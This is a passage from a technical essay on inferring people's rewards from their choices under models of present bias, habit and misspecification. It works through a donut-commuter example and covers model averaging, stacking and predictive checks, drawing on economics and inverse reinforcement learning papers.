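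People's beliefs about their own behavior also matter, because they separate naive people from sophisticated ones. Paul Heidhues and Philipp Strack, in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, mention contracts whose payoff depends on what the person later does. For example, a ticket might pay a small prize if the commuter has dinner at the café that evening. Forty minutes before reaching the donut shop, a sophisticated commuter with k = 2 expects to have dinner there with probability 0.27, and a naive one with probability 0.51. The price each would pay for the ticket should reflect these probabilities, provided the prize is too small to change what they do.

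### Choices made in advance

Advance choices also change the delay. Forty minutes before reaching the shop, the biased commuter values the donut at 1/5 and the dinner at 1.5/7, or about 0.21, so they reserve a donut 49% of the time. The rational commuter does so 73% of the time, as before. If the commuter is biased, each advance choice provides about 0.13 nats of evidence on average, so it would take about 36 to match ten immediate offers.

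People may also learn something between the two choices. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only 20% did so when they could choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with no bias could produce these figures. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of feeling so full on the day that the healthy snack is better by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1. On average the healthy snack is better by 0.2, so anyone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should choose it. If 38% of people don't know in advance and the rest do, then 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50%, choose the healthy snack in advance. On the day, only the 20% who feel full want it. Everyone who changes their mind switches to the unhealthy snack, just as they would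 if they were giving in to temptation.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that when people choose between any two options in advance and again later, and their tastes can vary in any way, the choices rule out an unbiased person only if the later choice always reverses the earlier one. They know of no study in which this happened. A library of Boltzmann planners supports stronger conclusions from the same data only because it assumes that the noise follows the same formula at both times.

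Estimates of the bias's strength are just as fragile. In another example from Strack and Taubinsky, people plan to do half of a task in the first period, but when the time comes, they choose to do 45% of it on average. Strack and Taubinsky estimate the present-bias factor, the extra discount on everything that isn't immediate (1 means no bias). The estimate ranges from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what they assume about what people learn between the two choices and how quickly effort becomes unpleasant. All of these assumptions fit the data exactly.

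One solution, which Strack and Taubinsky emphasize in the version they published in 2026, is to observe the prices people would pay as well as their choices. The prices must be in something whose value to the person doesn't change between the two choices, such as money in the distant future. In the snack example, an unbiased person who doesn't yet know how they will feel would pay 0.2 in advance to get the healthy snack. On the day, there is a 0.2 probability that they would pay 5 to get it and a 0.8 probability that they would pay 1 to avoid it, so the average is still 0.2 even though they usually reverse their choice. A bias towards the present would change the average, because on the day the snack is immediate but the money is still far away.

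### Paying for commitment

A person who pays to remove one of their own options seems to expect to choose badly. Within the usual models of present bias, this is evidence of a conflict between the person's present and later selves, a conflict that Gabaix and Laibson's patient forecasters don't have.

The signal can be very weak, though. Suppose that forty minutes before the shop, the commuter can commit to the dinner for free. For a sophisticated commuter with k = 2, committing raises the value of the evening from 0.204 to 0.214. With β = 2, they accept 51% of the time. A naive commuter accepts 50% of the time, because even they expect to make some random mistakes. The rational commuter who prefers donuts can only lose by committing, but still accepts by mistake 32% of the time. One acceptance therefore favors the sophisticated hypothesis over the rational one by only about 1.6 to 1.

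There is evidence of such mistakes in real purchases. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. About half of those who accepted a contract committing them to go more often also accepted one committing them to go less often. People who accepted contracts were hardly more likely to show time inconsistency on other measures. Making people more aware of their time inconsistency also reduced demand for the contracts, although we would expect awareness to increase it.

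Buying a commitment doesn't show that a person understands their own bias. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment that offered people with low incomes a savings account with a penalty they chose themselves. Of those who opened one, 55% defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to keep them saving.

Refusing commitment does not rule out bias either. Naive people see less need to commit, and Heidhues and Strack prove that in some settings even a sophisticated person with present bias would never want an earlier deadline. In their model, the burden of doing a task varies randomly from day to day, so an earlier deadline leaves fewer chances of a day when the burden is low.

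### What economists have proved about timing

In the same model, we can learn little from when people finish a task. Heidhues and Strack make two assumptions that help the observer: the payoff from doing the task comes from the same distribution every day, and the observer knows the probability that the person finishes on each day if they haven't already. They prove that this probability never falls as the deadline approaches, whether or not the person is biased. Conversely, for any pattern in which the probability never falls, and any degree of present bias, some distribution of payoffs would produce that pattern if the person is either sophisticated or fully naive.

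One example is a parking fine due within thirty days. An unbiased person and a sophisticated one with a present-bias factor of 0.8 face slightly different distributions of costs. Each has just over a 73% chance of paying on the last day if they haven't already paid, and their probabilities of paying differ by at most half a percentage point on any day.

In another example, the person is unbiased, but the observer assumes the wrong shape for the payoff distribution. Even when the assumed distribution has the correct mean and variance, the observer estimates a present-bias factor between 0.56 and 0.82, depending on the shape. The best-fitting of these shapes fits almost perfectly but still gives 0.82, so choosing the shape by fit would not reveal the error.

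It can help if the observer also learns, each day, how much the person would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. Near the deadline, this amount drops quickly if the person is waiting for a more convenient day, because few days remain, and more slowly if the person simply dislikes doing things now. In the example with an unbiased person, five days of such data are still consistent with any present-bias factor from 0.82 to 1.28. Twenty days determine the factor closely, but only if the observer already knows the ordinary discount factor. The method also assumes that the value of money to the person is proportional to the amount.

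### Holding today's reward fixed

Under an exclusion restriction, today's reward is the same in two situations, so any difference in behavior shows how much the person cares about the future. Suppose that on Fridays each donut comes with a voucher for another one twenty minutes later, also worth 1. The rational commuter then values buying a donut at 2 and buys one with probability 0.95. The biased commuter values it at 1.33 and buys one with probability 0.84. This difference separates the two commuters if the voucher doesn't affect how much they enjoy the first donut and the second is worth 1.

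Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that under exponential discounting, when the rewards are otherwise unknown, one such restriction leaves a finite number of possible discount factors, but not always just one. Present bias adds a second factor, so the observer needs at least two restrictions.

Abbring and colleagues show that in a problem with no final date and J possible situations, two restrictions usually leave at most J² pairs of factors, each with its own reward function that fits the behavior exactly. Their application to margarine purchases has 120 situations, so the limit would be 14,400 pairs. But they also assume that the prices of rival brands don't affect how much a household values buying a given brand today. This gives them thousands of restrictions, which can narrow the set much further.

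Even so, the data precisely determine only the product of the two factors, which governs how people weigh the present against the next period. Separating the factors requires comparing trade-offs further in the future. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* obtains a single solution for a sophisticated person's two factors and rewards from how their choices change over time in a problem with a final date.

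### Known rewards and the choice of questions

The observer can sometimes learn about the bias from a choice whose rewards they already know. For example, they could offer the commuter one donut now or two donuts in twenty minutes. If two donuts are worth twice as much as one, the rational commuter takes the single donut with probability 0.12, and the biased commuter takes it with probability 0.66. Shah and colleagues used tasks with known rewards to learn the planner itself. Either way, the observer has to assume that the person plans the same way when the reward is unknown.

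An observer who can ask only a few questions should choose the most informative ones. Let θ again stand for the reward, bias type and parameters together. The expected information from a question is

I(θ; answer) = H(θ) − average over possible answers of H(θ | answer),

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 0 when the observer is certain and 0.69 nats when two hypotheses are equally probable. For the two tied hypotheses, with equal prior probability, the calculation gives:

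| Choice offered to the commuter | Probability of choosing the first option if rational (v = 0.5) | Same if biased (v = 1.5, k = 2) | Expected information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut now or dinner in 20 minutes | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Donut in 10 minutes or dinner in 20 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Donut in 40 minutes or dinner in 60 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Donut or dinner, both now | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
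| One donut now or two in 20 minutes | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.17 |

The best question doesn't involve the dinner. An observer who had already assumed a bias type and wanted to learn only the dinner's value would have no reason to ask it. But the joint observer already knows from the evenings at the shop door that v/(1 + k) is 0.5, so it can work out the dinner's value, v, once it learns k.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) chooses questions by the same formula, but only to learn about rewards. Its robot learns how to carry a cup of coffee from demonstrations by a person who may have neglected something, such as how close the cup comes to people. The robot identifies what the person probably neglected and discards what the demonstrations seemed to show about it. It then asks the person to choose between pairs of movements that differ mainly in that respect.

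In simulations, the robot's reward estimates scored 13% higher after five questions than with a standard method that keeps the misleading evidence. Merker and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people, and telling them which feature to focus on improved the results further. In simulations with one neglected feature, however, the benefit of these instructions peaked after a few questions and then declined. Answers that consider only one feature, such as the distance to people, don't show how to weigh it against the others.

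The robot assumes a level of attention for each feature instead of inferring it. In a joint version, attention would be another unknown in θ, and the robot could ask questions to find out whether the person had followed the instruction.

### What people say about their mistakes

Most people can describe some of their own mistakes. The essay *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes treating something as a bias only if the person would endorse calling it one. If the commuter says they wish they could walk past the donut shop, the observer can treat the discounting as a bias. If the commuter says they care less about later pleasures, the discounting belongs in the reward function. Asking the person settles a question that their choices could not, but it gives their considered judgments authority over their actions.

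Such statements also need a likelihood. Suppose that people who prefer the dinner say "I should have had the dinner" after 80% of donuts, and people who prefer the donut say it after 20%. One such statement then multiplies the odds that the person prefers the dinner by 4. If both groups say it after 80% of donuts because it sounds responsible, the statement gives no evidence about which they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgments of their own values can depend on something as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. *Learning (meta-)preferences* adds that a program could influence the answers through its choice of questions. It suggests using data that the program can't affect, such as the person's behavior over the past year. Using only such data conflicts with letting the program choose the most informative questions.

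*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes the hope that a few labeled examples of biases and preferences would be enough to get started. A program that had learned from them what a bias is could then use psychology papers and novels as information about people, instead of treating them as more behavior to predict. But the labels may not generalize well, because, Armstrong argues, some biases closely resemble preferences. The anchoring bias behind the social security experiment, for instance, is formally very similar to a taste. In that case, neither more text nor a more intelligent program would solve the problem.

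Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested looking for cases where people's actions differ from what they approve of. Someone's preferences and beliefs should be the same whether they are acting or judging an action, so such a difference would point to bias. For example, the commuter might choose the donut on 73% of evenings but, when asked which choice they approve of, name the dinner 73% of the time.

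The biased commuter who values the dinner at 1.5 would do this if they don't discount when giving approval. But so would a rational commuter who values it at 0.5 and adds 1 for healthy food when someone asks. The observer can tell from the disagreement that something differs between acting and approving, but still has to assume which is closer to what the commuter values. Martin expected that some labels would still be necessary, though perhaps fewer.

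### Looking at how the decision is made

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate another normative assumption in an appendix, with the poker hand in which Alice may want either to win or to let Bob win. They imagine two short programs she might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates her chance from how confidently Bob is playing and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but we could learn what she wants by reading the one she is running.

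This assumes that the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. If the variable called "probability of winning" held something else, the conclusion could be wrong, and a human brain has no labels. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in practice we could watch Alice in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's cards. But we would interpret that behavior using the assumptions we already have about people.

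A program for the commuter could store 1.5 for the dinner and divide it by 3, or store 0.5 and not divide it. With either program, the commuter buys a donut on 73.1% of evenings. An observer who reads the program can learn what the commuter wants only if they already know that the stored number is the dinner's value to the commuter and that the division is a mistake.

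## What model averaging does when no candidate is right

The tests in the previous section help an observer choose between a rational model of a commuter and a biased one, assuming one of them is correct. A real commuter may fit neither model, and the joint posterior can't show this because its probabilities add up to 1 across the candidate models whatever the person is like.

### Three relations between the library and the truth

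Statisticians distinguish three situations, which Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, define as follows:

- In the M-closed situation, one of the candidates is the true process, though the observer doesn't know which.
- In the M-complete situation, the true process is not among the candidates. The observer has a fuller model that they believe, but uses the candidates because they are easier to compute or explain.
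- In the M-open situation, the observer knows that the true process is not among the candidates and can't write it down.

Inference about a simulated commuter drawn from the library is M-closed. Inference would be M-complete if the observer had a faithful simulation of a commuter but used the library because the simulation was very slow. Inference about real people is M-open. In *Bayesian Aggregation*, Yao (2019) sees little reason to believe that any model matches the truth except in rare cases such as computer simulations.

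Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also think that no model of human behavior will ever be completely free of error, except perhaps in narrow domains. They cite evidence that human data differ detectably from data simulated with the standard models. More elaborate models leave things out too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods for learning a person's suboptimality all assume that the person's policy stays fixed over time.

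Some errors come from the description of the situation, before any question of bias arises. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. The blow is evidence about his values only if it counts as an action, and the software that labels actions in a video determines this before inference begins. They also imagine someone who keeps forgetting passwords. Because it is hard to model which strings of characters people forget, a program might infer that this person wants to reset passwords.

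A longer library would cover some of these cases, but it would still be M-open, meaning that it doesn't contain the true model. Yao explains that a candidate's posterior probability is the expected payoff of a bet that pays 1 if that candidate is the true model and 0 otherwise. If no candidate is true, every bet pays 0, so the weights can't be read as the probabilities that the candidates are true.

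### Why the weight gathers on one candidate

Each evening's choice multiplies the odds between two candidates, A and B, by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a sum with one term per evening. Over many evenings, the average term approaches its expected value under the true process:

(log odds of A over B) / (number of evenings) → KL(truth, B) − KL(truth, A)

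Here KL(truth, A) is the KL divergence of A from the truth, in nats per evening. If A is even slightly closer to the truth, the log odds grow in proportion to the number of evenings, so the odds grow exponentially. The prior odds contribute a fixed amount, which soon stops mattering.

In the M-closed situation, the true candidate has a divergence of 0 and is normally selected, which is what we want. In the other two situations, the candidate with the smallest divergence is selected, however large that divergence is. Yao and colleagues therefore warn that Bayesian model averaging ends up selecting a single model. Yao adds that this happens no matter how close the next-best candidates are.

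*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a limited set of parameter values. The set can contain several points, and the posterior may keep shifting among them indefinitely. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gave conditions under which it collapses to one point. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to much richer models, where the posterior concentrates near the points that minimize KL divergence. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that such models need extra assumptions. A short list of fixed hypotheses, like the commuter's, avoids most of these complications.

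### A commuter with a habit

Suppose the commuter values the donut at 1 and the dinner at 0.5, and doesn't discount. As before, β is 2. But the commuter also tends to repeat the previous evening's choice, with a habit term of 0.88 in the exponent.

Without the habit, the commuter would buy a donut with probability 0.731. With it, the probability is 0.868 after a donut and 0.530 after a dinner. In the long run, the commuter buys a donut on 80% of evenings.

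The observer's library has a rational type and a biased type that discounts hyperbolically with k = 5, but it doesn't include habit. Under each type, v can be 0.5 or 1.5, which gives four hypotheses that start with equal probability. The table compares them after 600 evenings with 480 donuts.

| Hypothesis | Predicted donut rate | KL divergence from the truth (nats per evening) | Odds in favor of the leader |
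|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, v = 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.050 | (leader) |
| Rational, v = 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.062 | 1,200 to 1 |
| Biased, v = 0.5 | 0.862 | 0.064 | 3,400 to 1 |
| Rational, v = 1.5 | 0.269 | 0.662 | over 10¹⁵⁰ to 1 |

The leading hypothesis is wrong about both the bias and the reward. The observer assigns a probability of 0.999 to the commuter preferring the dinner, but the commuter prefers the donut and has no bias against the dinner. A program acting on this conclusion would steer the commuter to the café every evening, leaving the commuter 0.5 worse off each time.

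The observer can't tell from the posterior that all four hypotheses are wrong. Each loses 0.049 nats per evening because it can't represent the habit, but this shared loss cancels when the observer compares them. The 0.012-nat difference between the first two rows determines the result. To detect the shared loss, the observer would have to check the library against the data, for example by counting how often donuts follow donuts.

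An observer who considered only the rational type would have correctly inferred v = 0.5, because 480 donuts in 600 evenings overwhelmingly favor 0.5 over 1.5, the only other option. Adding a bias type to a library can therefore make the inferred reward less accurate if the person has a different quirk that produces choices similar to those the new type predicts.

### How much luck is involved

The odds of 1,200 to 1 assume exactly 480 donuts. The result is sensitive to chance, because each donut in place of a dinner multiplies the leading hypothesis's odds over the rational hypothesis with v = 0.5 by 1.65. With 460 donuts, the rational hypothesis would be ahead by 18 to 1.

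Such a difference isn't unusual. Habit makes donut evenings come in runs, so the number of donuts in 600 evenings has a standard deviation of about 14, compared with about 9 under the leading hypothesis. In roughly 15% of records this long, the rational hypothesis would beat the eventual winner. The observer would often be very confident in whichever hypothesis came out ahead.

*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in linear regression. It finds that the odds between two models vary widely from sample to sample when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each has a lot of flexibility that the other lacks, or when they underestimate the variability of the data. The last condition applies to the habit example.

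Oelrich and colleagues also reanalyzed two published studies. In a comparison of nine models of the economy, one model had a posterior probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times and recomputed the probabilities. In 35% of the resamples, one model exceeded 0.99, but which model it was varied among five of the nine. In a brain-imaging study with 25 subjects, the original analysis gave a probability of almost 1 that sound entered the network through one region. Some resamples supported another region just as strongly.

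The extreme case is a tie between wrong models. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example in which the only candidates are a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. If the real coin is fair, both candidates are equally wrong, but 55 heads in 100 tosses favor the second by about a million to one, and more than a third of 100-toss runs are at least that uneven. More tosses make the problem worse, because the surplus of heads or tails tends to grow. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, found the same polarization when biologists use Bayesian methods to choose between evolutionary trees. With large datasets and equally wrong models, the method can assign nearly all the probability to one of them.

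Bias types tend to be few and far apart, the arrangement Oelrich and colleagues warn about. Variety still helps a library cover more kinds of people, so the remedy is probably to fill the gaps between types rather than remove any. A continuous parameter such as k surrounds each hypothesis with similar ones. But *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a blog post about the paper of the same name, points out that a list of models can always be embedded in a continuous space and a continuous model can be cut into a list. It is hard to say in principle why we should trust the posterior in one form and not the other.

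### Similar behavior, different rewards

KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts choices, but the observer wants to know the reward. A hypothesis can predict choices well and still be far off about the reward, and vice versa. For example, someone who discounts steeply and values dinner highly may act much the same at the shop door as someone who has a strong habit and values dinner little.

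Steinhardt and Evans give an example with a longer delay, in which someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but small errors about how the person pursues it could bring its accuracy below 99%, making the model with the wrong reward more accurate. The share of choices that reveal the goal shrinks as the delay grows.

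A better model of the person should in theory also predict the details of behavior better, such as which parts of the task the person does most carefully. Steinhardt and Evans take this objection seriously but doubt that a better model will reliably predict better. For years, the language models that best predicted the next word treated text as a simple chain, although linguists had good reason to think sentences have a tree structure.

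They also ran a joint inference in which a larger library did help. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One observer assumes she is rational but noisy. The other allows that she may also be a hyperbolic discounter, and infers the discounting, the noise and the value of the task together. After six days of waiting, the first observer is very confident that the task is worth less to Alice than the effort, while the second never becomes confident of this. When Alice finally does the work, the first observer's estimate jumps back almost to where it started, because if she is rational but noisy, only a lot of noise can explain the whole sequence.

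Adding hyperbolic discounting to the library prevents the observer from making a mistake about Alice but causes one about the commuter with a habit. The outcome depends on whether the library's errors resemble the effects of a different reward.

Sometimes a wrong model can't fit the behavior, even with extra parameters to adjust. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* describes a simulated driver who notices only some of the obstacles. The observer wrongly assumed unlimited attention, but could adjust extra rewards, the discount rate and two kinds of noise. No setting captured the driver's behavior in one simple scenario. This failure is better than inferring a wrong reward that fits well, because the poor fit is a sign that the model is wrong.

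### When reward error stays in proportion

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model of a person guarantees a nearly correct reward. They consider an observer who uses a single model and picks the reward parameters that make the data most probable.

In the worst case, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the assumed model is almost right. Suppose that actions can take any value in a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset and any assumed model, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose behavior is as close to the model as we like in every situation, but whose reward the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person strongly overvalues actions in tiny ranges around those in the dataset, but only if they have a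 particular reward function. The ranges are so narrow that they barely affect the KL divergence between the person's behavior and the model, but they contain every action the observer sees.

Real people are unlikely to have biases tailored to the observer's dataset. So Hong and colleagues look for conditions that rule such cases out. Their main one is strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c, for both the real person and the model. If the data also single out one reward, then on average

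squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × KL(person, model),

where the divergence is an average over the situations that the person actually encounters, taken at the true reward.

The limit on the error in v depends heavily on the constant c. Suppose v can be anything from 0 to 2, and consider the commuter with the habit again. For an observer who assumes the rational type, c is about 0.20 and the divergence is 0.062, so the formula limits the error to 0.79. The best-fitting value is 0.31, which is off by only 0.19. For an observer who assumes the biased type with k = 5, the divergence is almost the same, 0.064, but c falls to 0.012 because steep discounting makes behavior respond only weakly to v. The limit therefore rises to 3.3, which is more than the whole range of v. The best-fitting value is 1.84, which reverses the preference.

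In practice, the theorem suggests that a small modeling error does little harm when choices respond strongly to the reward, but may do a lot when they respond weakly. The types in a bias library often weaken that response, because discounting, pessimism and inattention all make some reward count for less.

A library with both types doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions, because the theorem assumes a single best answer and the likelihood here has two equally high peaks, at v = 0.31 for the rational type and v = 1.84 for the biased type. Even with one type, log-concavity can fail. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid where going up is best if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

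Their experiments were more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could take a risky route past lava to a goal of unknown value, or settle for something nearer worth 1. Some simulated people underestimated the 30% chance of slipping, and others discounted too steeply. The error in the inferred value rose with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally. The same held in a game about landing a spacecraft, including when the simulated player was still learning.

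A test with real behavior used a program trained to imitate ten people playing the landing game. The observer's model of the player was a mixture of this program and a near-perfect player. The observer's estimate of where the player wanted to land improved steadily as the program's share of the mixture increased.

Each of these models was a step straight towards the truth, which makes improvement more likely. Researchers who add bias types one at a time can't be sure that each step goes in that direction. For the commuter with the habit, moving from the rational hypothesis with v = 0.5 to the biased one with v = 1.5 improves the predictions and reverses the preference. Hong and colleagues also prove limits on the divergence for particular biases, but these can be extremely loose. For their grid, with five actions, rewards of up to 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, the formula allows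 a person who really uses 0.9 to differ from the model by 1,200 nats per choice, whereas a model that guessed among the five actions at random would differ from the person by at most 1.6 nats.

### Which errors an observer can tolerate

Skalse and Abate ask which errors in a model of a person still leave the observer's conclusion correct, given unlimited data. If the observer assumes perfect rationality, any error can make the conclusion wrong. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model will still infer a reward function whose best policy is correct, provided the real person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often in every situation.

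This explains why the observer with only the rational type did well. The commuter with the habit usually buys a donut, even after a dinner, and the donut is the better option. The commuter in the earlier sections who discounts at the shop door usually takes the worse option, so the theorem does not cover that case.

Under the Boltzmann model, an observer who needs to rank every policy correctly, and not only find the best one, can be wrong only about β. A wrong β rescales the rewards, which doesn't change the ranking. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong, even the policy ranked first may not be the best.

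In that paper, a reward function was either equivalent to the true one or not, so a tiny error counted the same as a huge one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces this with a distance that is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The results are still pessimistic. If either the observer's discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the truth.

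A tiny error can do this. Suppose the walk to the café is worth −88.5 and the dinner, one step later, is worth 100. The right discount factor for judging the evening is 0.9, so going to the café is worth −88.5 + 90 = 1.5, which beats the donut. But the commuter is slightly myopic and uses a factor of 0.89, so the café seems worth only 0.5 to them. An observer who knows what the dinner is worth but assumes a factor of 0.9 will infer that the walk is worth −89.5 and conclude that the donut is better.

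The example depends on large rewards that almost cancel. If no reward can exceed 3, the same error in the discount factor changes the café's value by at most 0.03. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward function. A prior that makes extreme rewards improbable has much of the same effect, but gives no guarantee.

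They also prove that if behavior changes continuously with the reward, as in the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce an inferred reward almost as far from the truth as possible. For example, two commuters with opposite preferences can behave almost identically. One who values the dinner at 1.01 buys a donut on 49.5% of evenings, and one who values it at 0.99 does so on 50.5%.

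The two pairs of results use different measures of error, which is why they seem to conflict. Hong and colleagues would count 0.99 and 1.01 as very close, while Skalse and Abate would count them as opposites. Skalse and Abate object, with some justification, that the distance between reward parameters can be small when the rankings are reversed and large when they are the same. But if a program confused these two commuters, either would lose only 0.01 an evening. Because Skalse and Abate's distance ignores scale, it gives this mistake the same weight as the one about the commuter with the habit, which causes a loss of 0.5. Neither measure gives the loss that the person would actually suffer.

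*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a single reward function close to the true one explains the person's behavior in every environment, and shows that the learned reward then carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behavior does. A person with an unexpected β can meet this condition, since a rescaled reward explains everything they do, but a hyperbolic discounter generally can't. For example, with k = 2 and v = 1.5, the commuter acts as if the dinner were worth 0.5 at the shop door and 1.5 when someone delivers it to the station.

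### Where averaging still helps

With little data, the weights aren't concentrated on one candidate. After ten evenings with eight donuts, the observer watching the commuter with the habit assigns a probability of 0.36 to the commuter preferring the dinner. The probability rises to 0.64 after 100 evenings with 80 donuts, and to 0.999 after 600 with 480. The early answer is the best of the three because it leans the right way and leaves a lot of doubt.

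Averaging also helps when candidates with similar predictions disagree about the reward. Suppose the library had a finer grid for v and included a rational commuter with v = 0.3, who buys a donut with probability 0.802. After the same 600 evenings, the odds would favor this hypothesis over the biased one with v = 1.5 by only 1.8 to 1, and the probability that the commuter prefers the dinner would be 0.35 instead of 0.999. Because the two predict almost the same choices, chance variation shifts the odds between them slowly, and the odds stay within 10 to 1 in most records of this length. Averaging then keeps weight on both explanations, as it does for ties between correct candidates. Selecting the more probable one would discard the other on very weak evidence.

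Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, argues for averaging because, when different models capture different aspects of reality, choosing one gives conclusions that are biased or too precise. He cites a study of whether the death penalty deters murder. Its estimates of lives saved per execution ranged from −63.6 to 20.9 depending on the assumptions, a range that reporting any single model would have hidden.

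Averaging can predict better than every candidate if their errors cancel. The rational hypothesis with v = 0.5 predicts too few donuts (0.731), and the biased one with v = 0.5 predicts too many (0.862). An equal mixture of the two predicts 0.797, which is closer to the true 0.80 than the winner's 0.818, and both hypotheses have the right reward. Bayesian weights don't preserve this advantage because they score each hypothesis separately, and both of these score lower than the winner. Stacking can preserve it because it scores the mixture as a whole.

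Such cancellation requires candidates that err in different directions, and Yao expects averaging to be most useful when the candidates are dissimilar. But the Bayesian weights of dissimilar candidates also vary most from sample to sample. For example, a change of ten donuts in 600 evenings changes the odds between the two hypotheses with v = 0.5 by a factor of about 4,000.

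## Checking, reweighting and extending the library

In the habit example, the observer became 99.9% sure of a false conclusion, and nothing in the posterior showed that it was false. An observer who suspects that no candidate is right can test the library's predictions, choose the weights differently, treat each choice as weaker evidence, or add candidates.

### Predictive checks

A predictive check compares the real record with records simulated from the fitted library. The observer draws a hypothesis from the posterior, simulates 600 evenings under it, and computes a summary called a diagnostic. After repeating this many times, the observer compares the real record's diagnostic with the simulated ones. If nearly all the simulated values lie on the same side of the real value, the library fails to reproduce the feature of the behavior that the diagnostic measures.

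The choice of diagnostic determines what a check can find. The total of 480 donuts is not very surprising under the leading hypothesis (biased, k = 5, v = 1.5), which predicts about 491 and gives 480 or fewer in roughly one simulated record in seven. The order of the choices is much more informative. The real commuter buys a donut on 87% of evenings that follow a donut and on 53% of those that follow a dinner, a gap of 34 percentage points. No candidate predicts any gap, and in simulated records it varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The gap can also be detected early. After 100 evenings, a typical gap is already more than three standard deviations from zero, while the posterior probability that the commuter prefers the dinner is still only 0.64.

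Some diagnostics can never detect a bad fit, because the same data are used to fit the model and to test it. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, give an example in which the model assumes a normal distribution with unknown mean, but the data come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces far more extreme values. If the diagnostic is the mean, about half of the simulated means exceed the real one however badly the model fits, because fitting has already matched the mean. The same would happen to the donut total if v could take any value. A rational commuter with v = 0.31 buys donuts on 80% of evenings, so the total would look unremarkable.

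Moran and colleagues therefore fit the model to one part of the data and check it against the rest. They prove that a correct model then fails only at the rate the test is set to, and that in the Cauchy example the wrong model almost always fails once there is enough data. For the commuter, holding out data helps less than choosing a better diagnostic. Habit produces runs of donuts, so the two halves of the record differ more than they would if the evenings were independent. But a test of the donut total that rejects a correct model 5% of the time would reject this library only about 17% of the time.

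The log likelihood, a common general-purpose diagnostic, is no better here. Every candidate treats the evenings as independent, so the likelihood depends only on the number of donuts, not their order.

*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends checks that are likely to fail if the model would mislead us about the questions we care about most, though it offers no general rule for choosing them. The boxed dinner from the section on separating evidence is one such check. The leading hypothesis predicts that the commuter will take the donut on 27% of evenings when both foods are available at once. The real commuter, who has a habit but no bias against later rewards, would still take it on about 80%.

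A wrong model that fits the data as well as the right one will pass every check. For example, a commuter who values the dinner at 1.5 but wrongly thinks the café is open only one evening in three behaves at the shop door just like a rational commuter with v = 0.5. If the library contains only the rational type, the observer will find nothing wrong and conclude that this commuter prefers donuts.

### Stacking

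Stacking chooses the weights that make the mixture predict well:

maximize over w: (1/n) × Σ over evenings i of log [ Σ over candidates j of w_j × P_j(choice i | all the other choices) ]

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For each evening, the observer fits every candidate to the other evenings and records the probability that candidate gives to the choice left out, so no candidate is scored on a choice it was fitted to.

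Refitting every candidate 600 times would be slow, so Yao and colleagues fit each candidate once and draw samples from its posterior. To approximate leaving out evening i, they give more weight to the samples under which that evening's choice is improbable. A few samples can get very large weights, so they smooth the largest 20% of the weights with a fitted curve. If the curve's shape shows that the approximation is unreliable, they refit the candidate without that evening.

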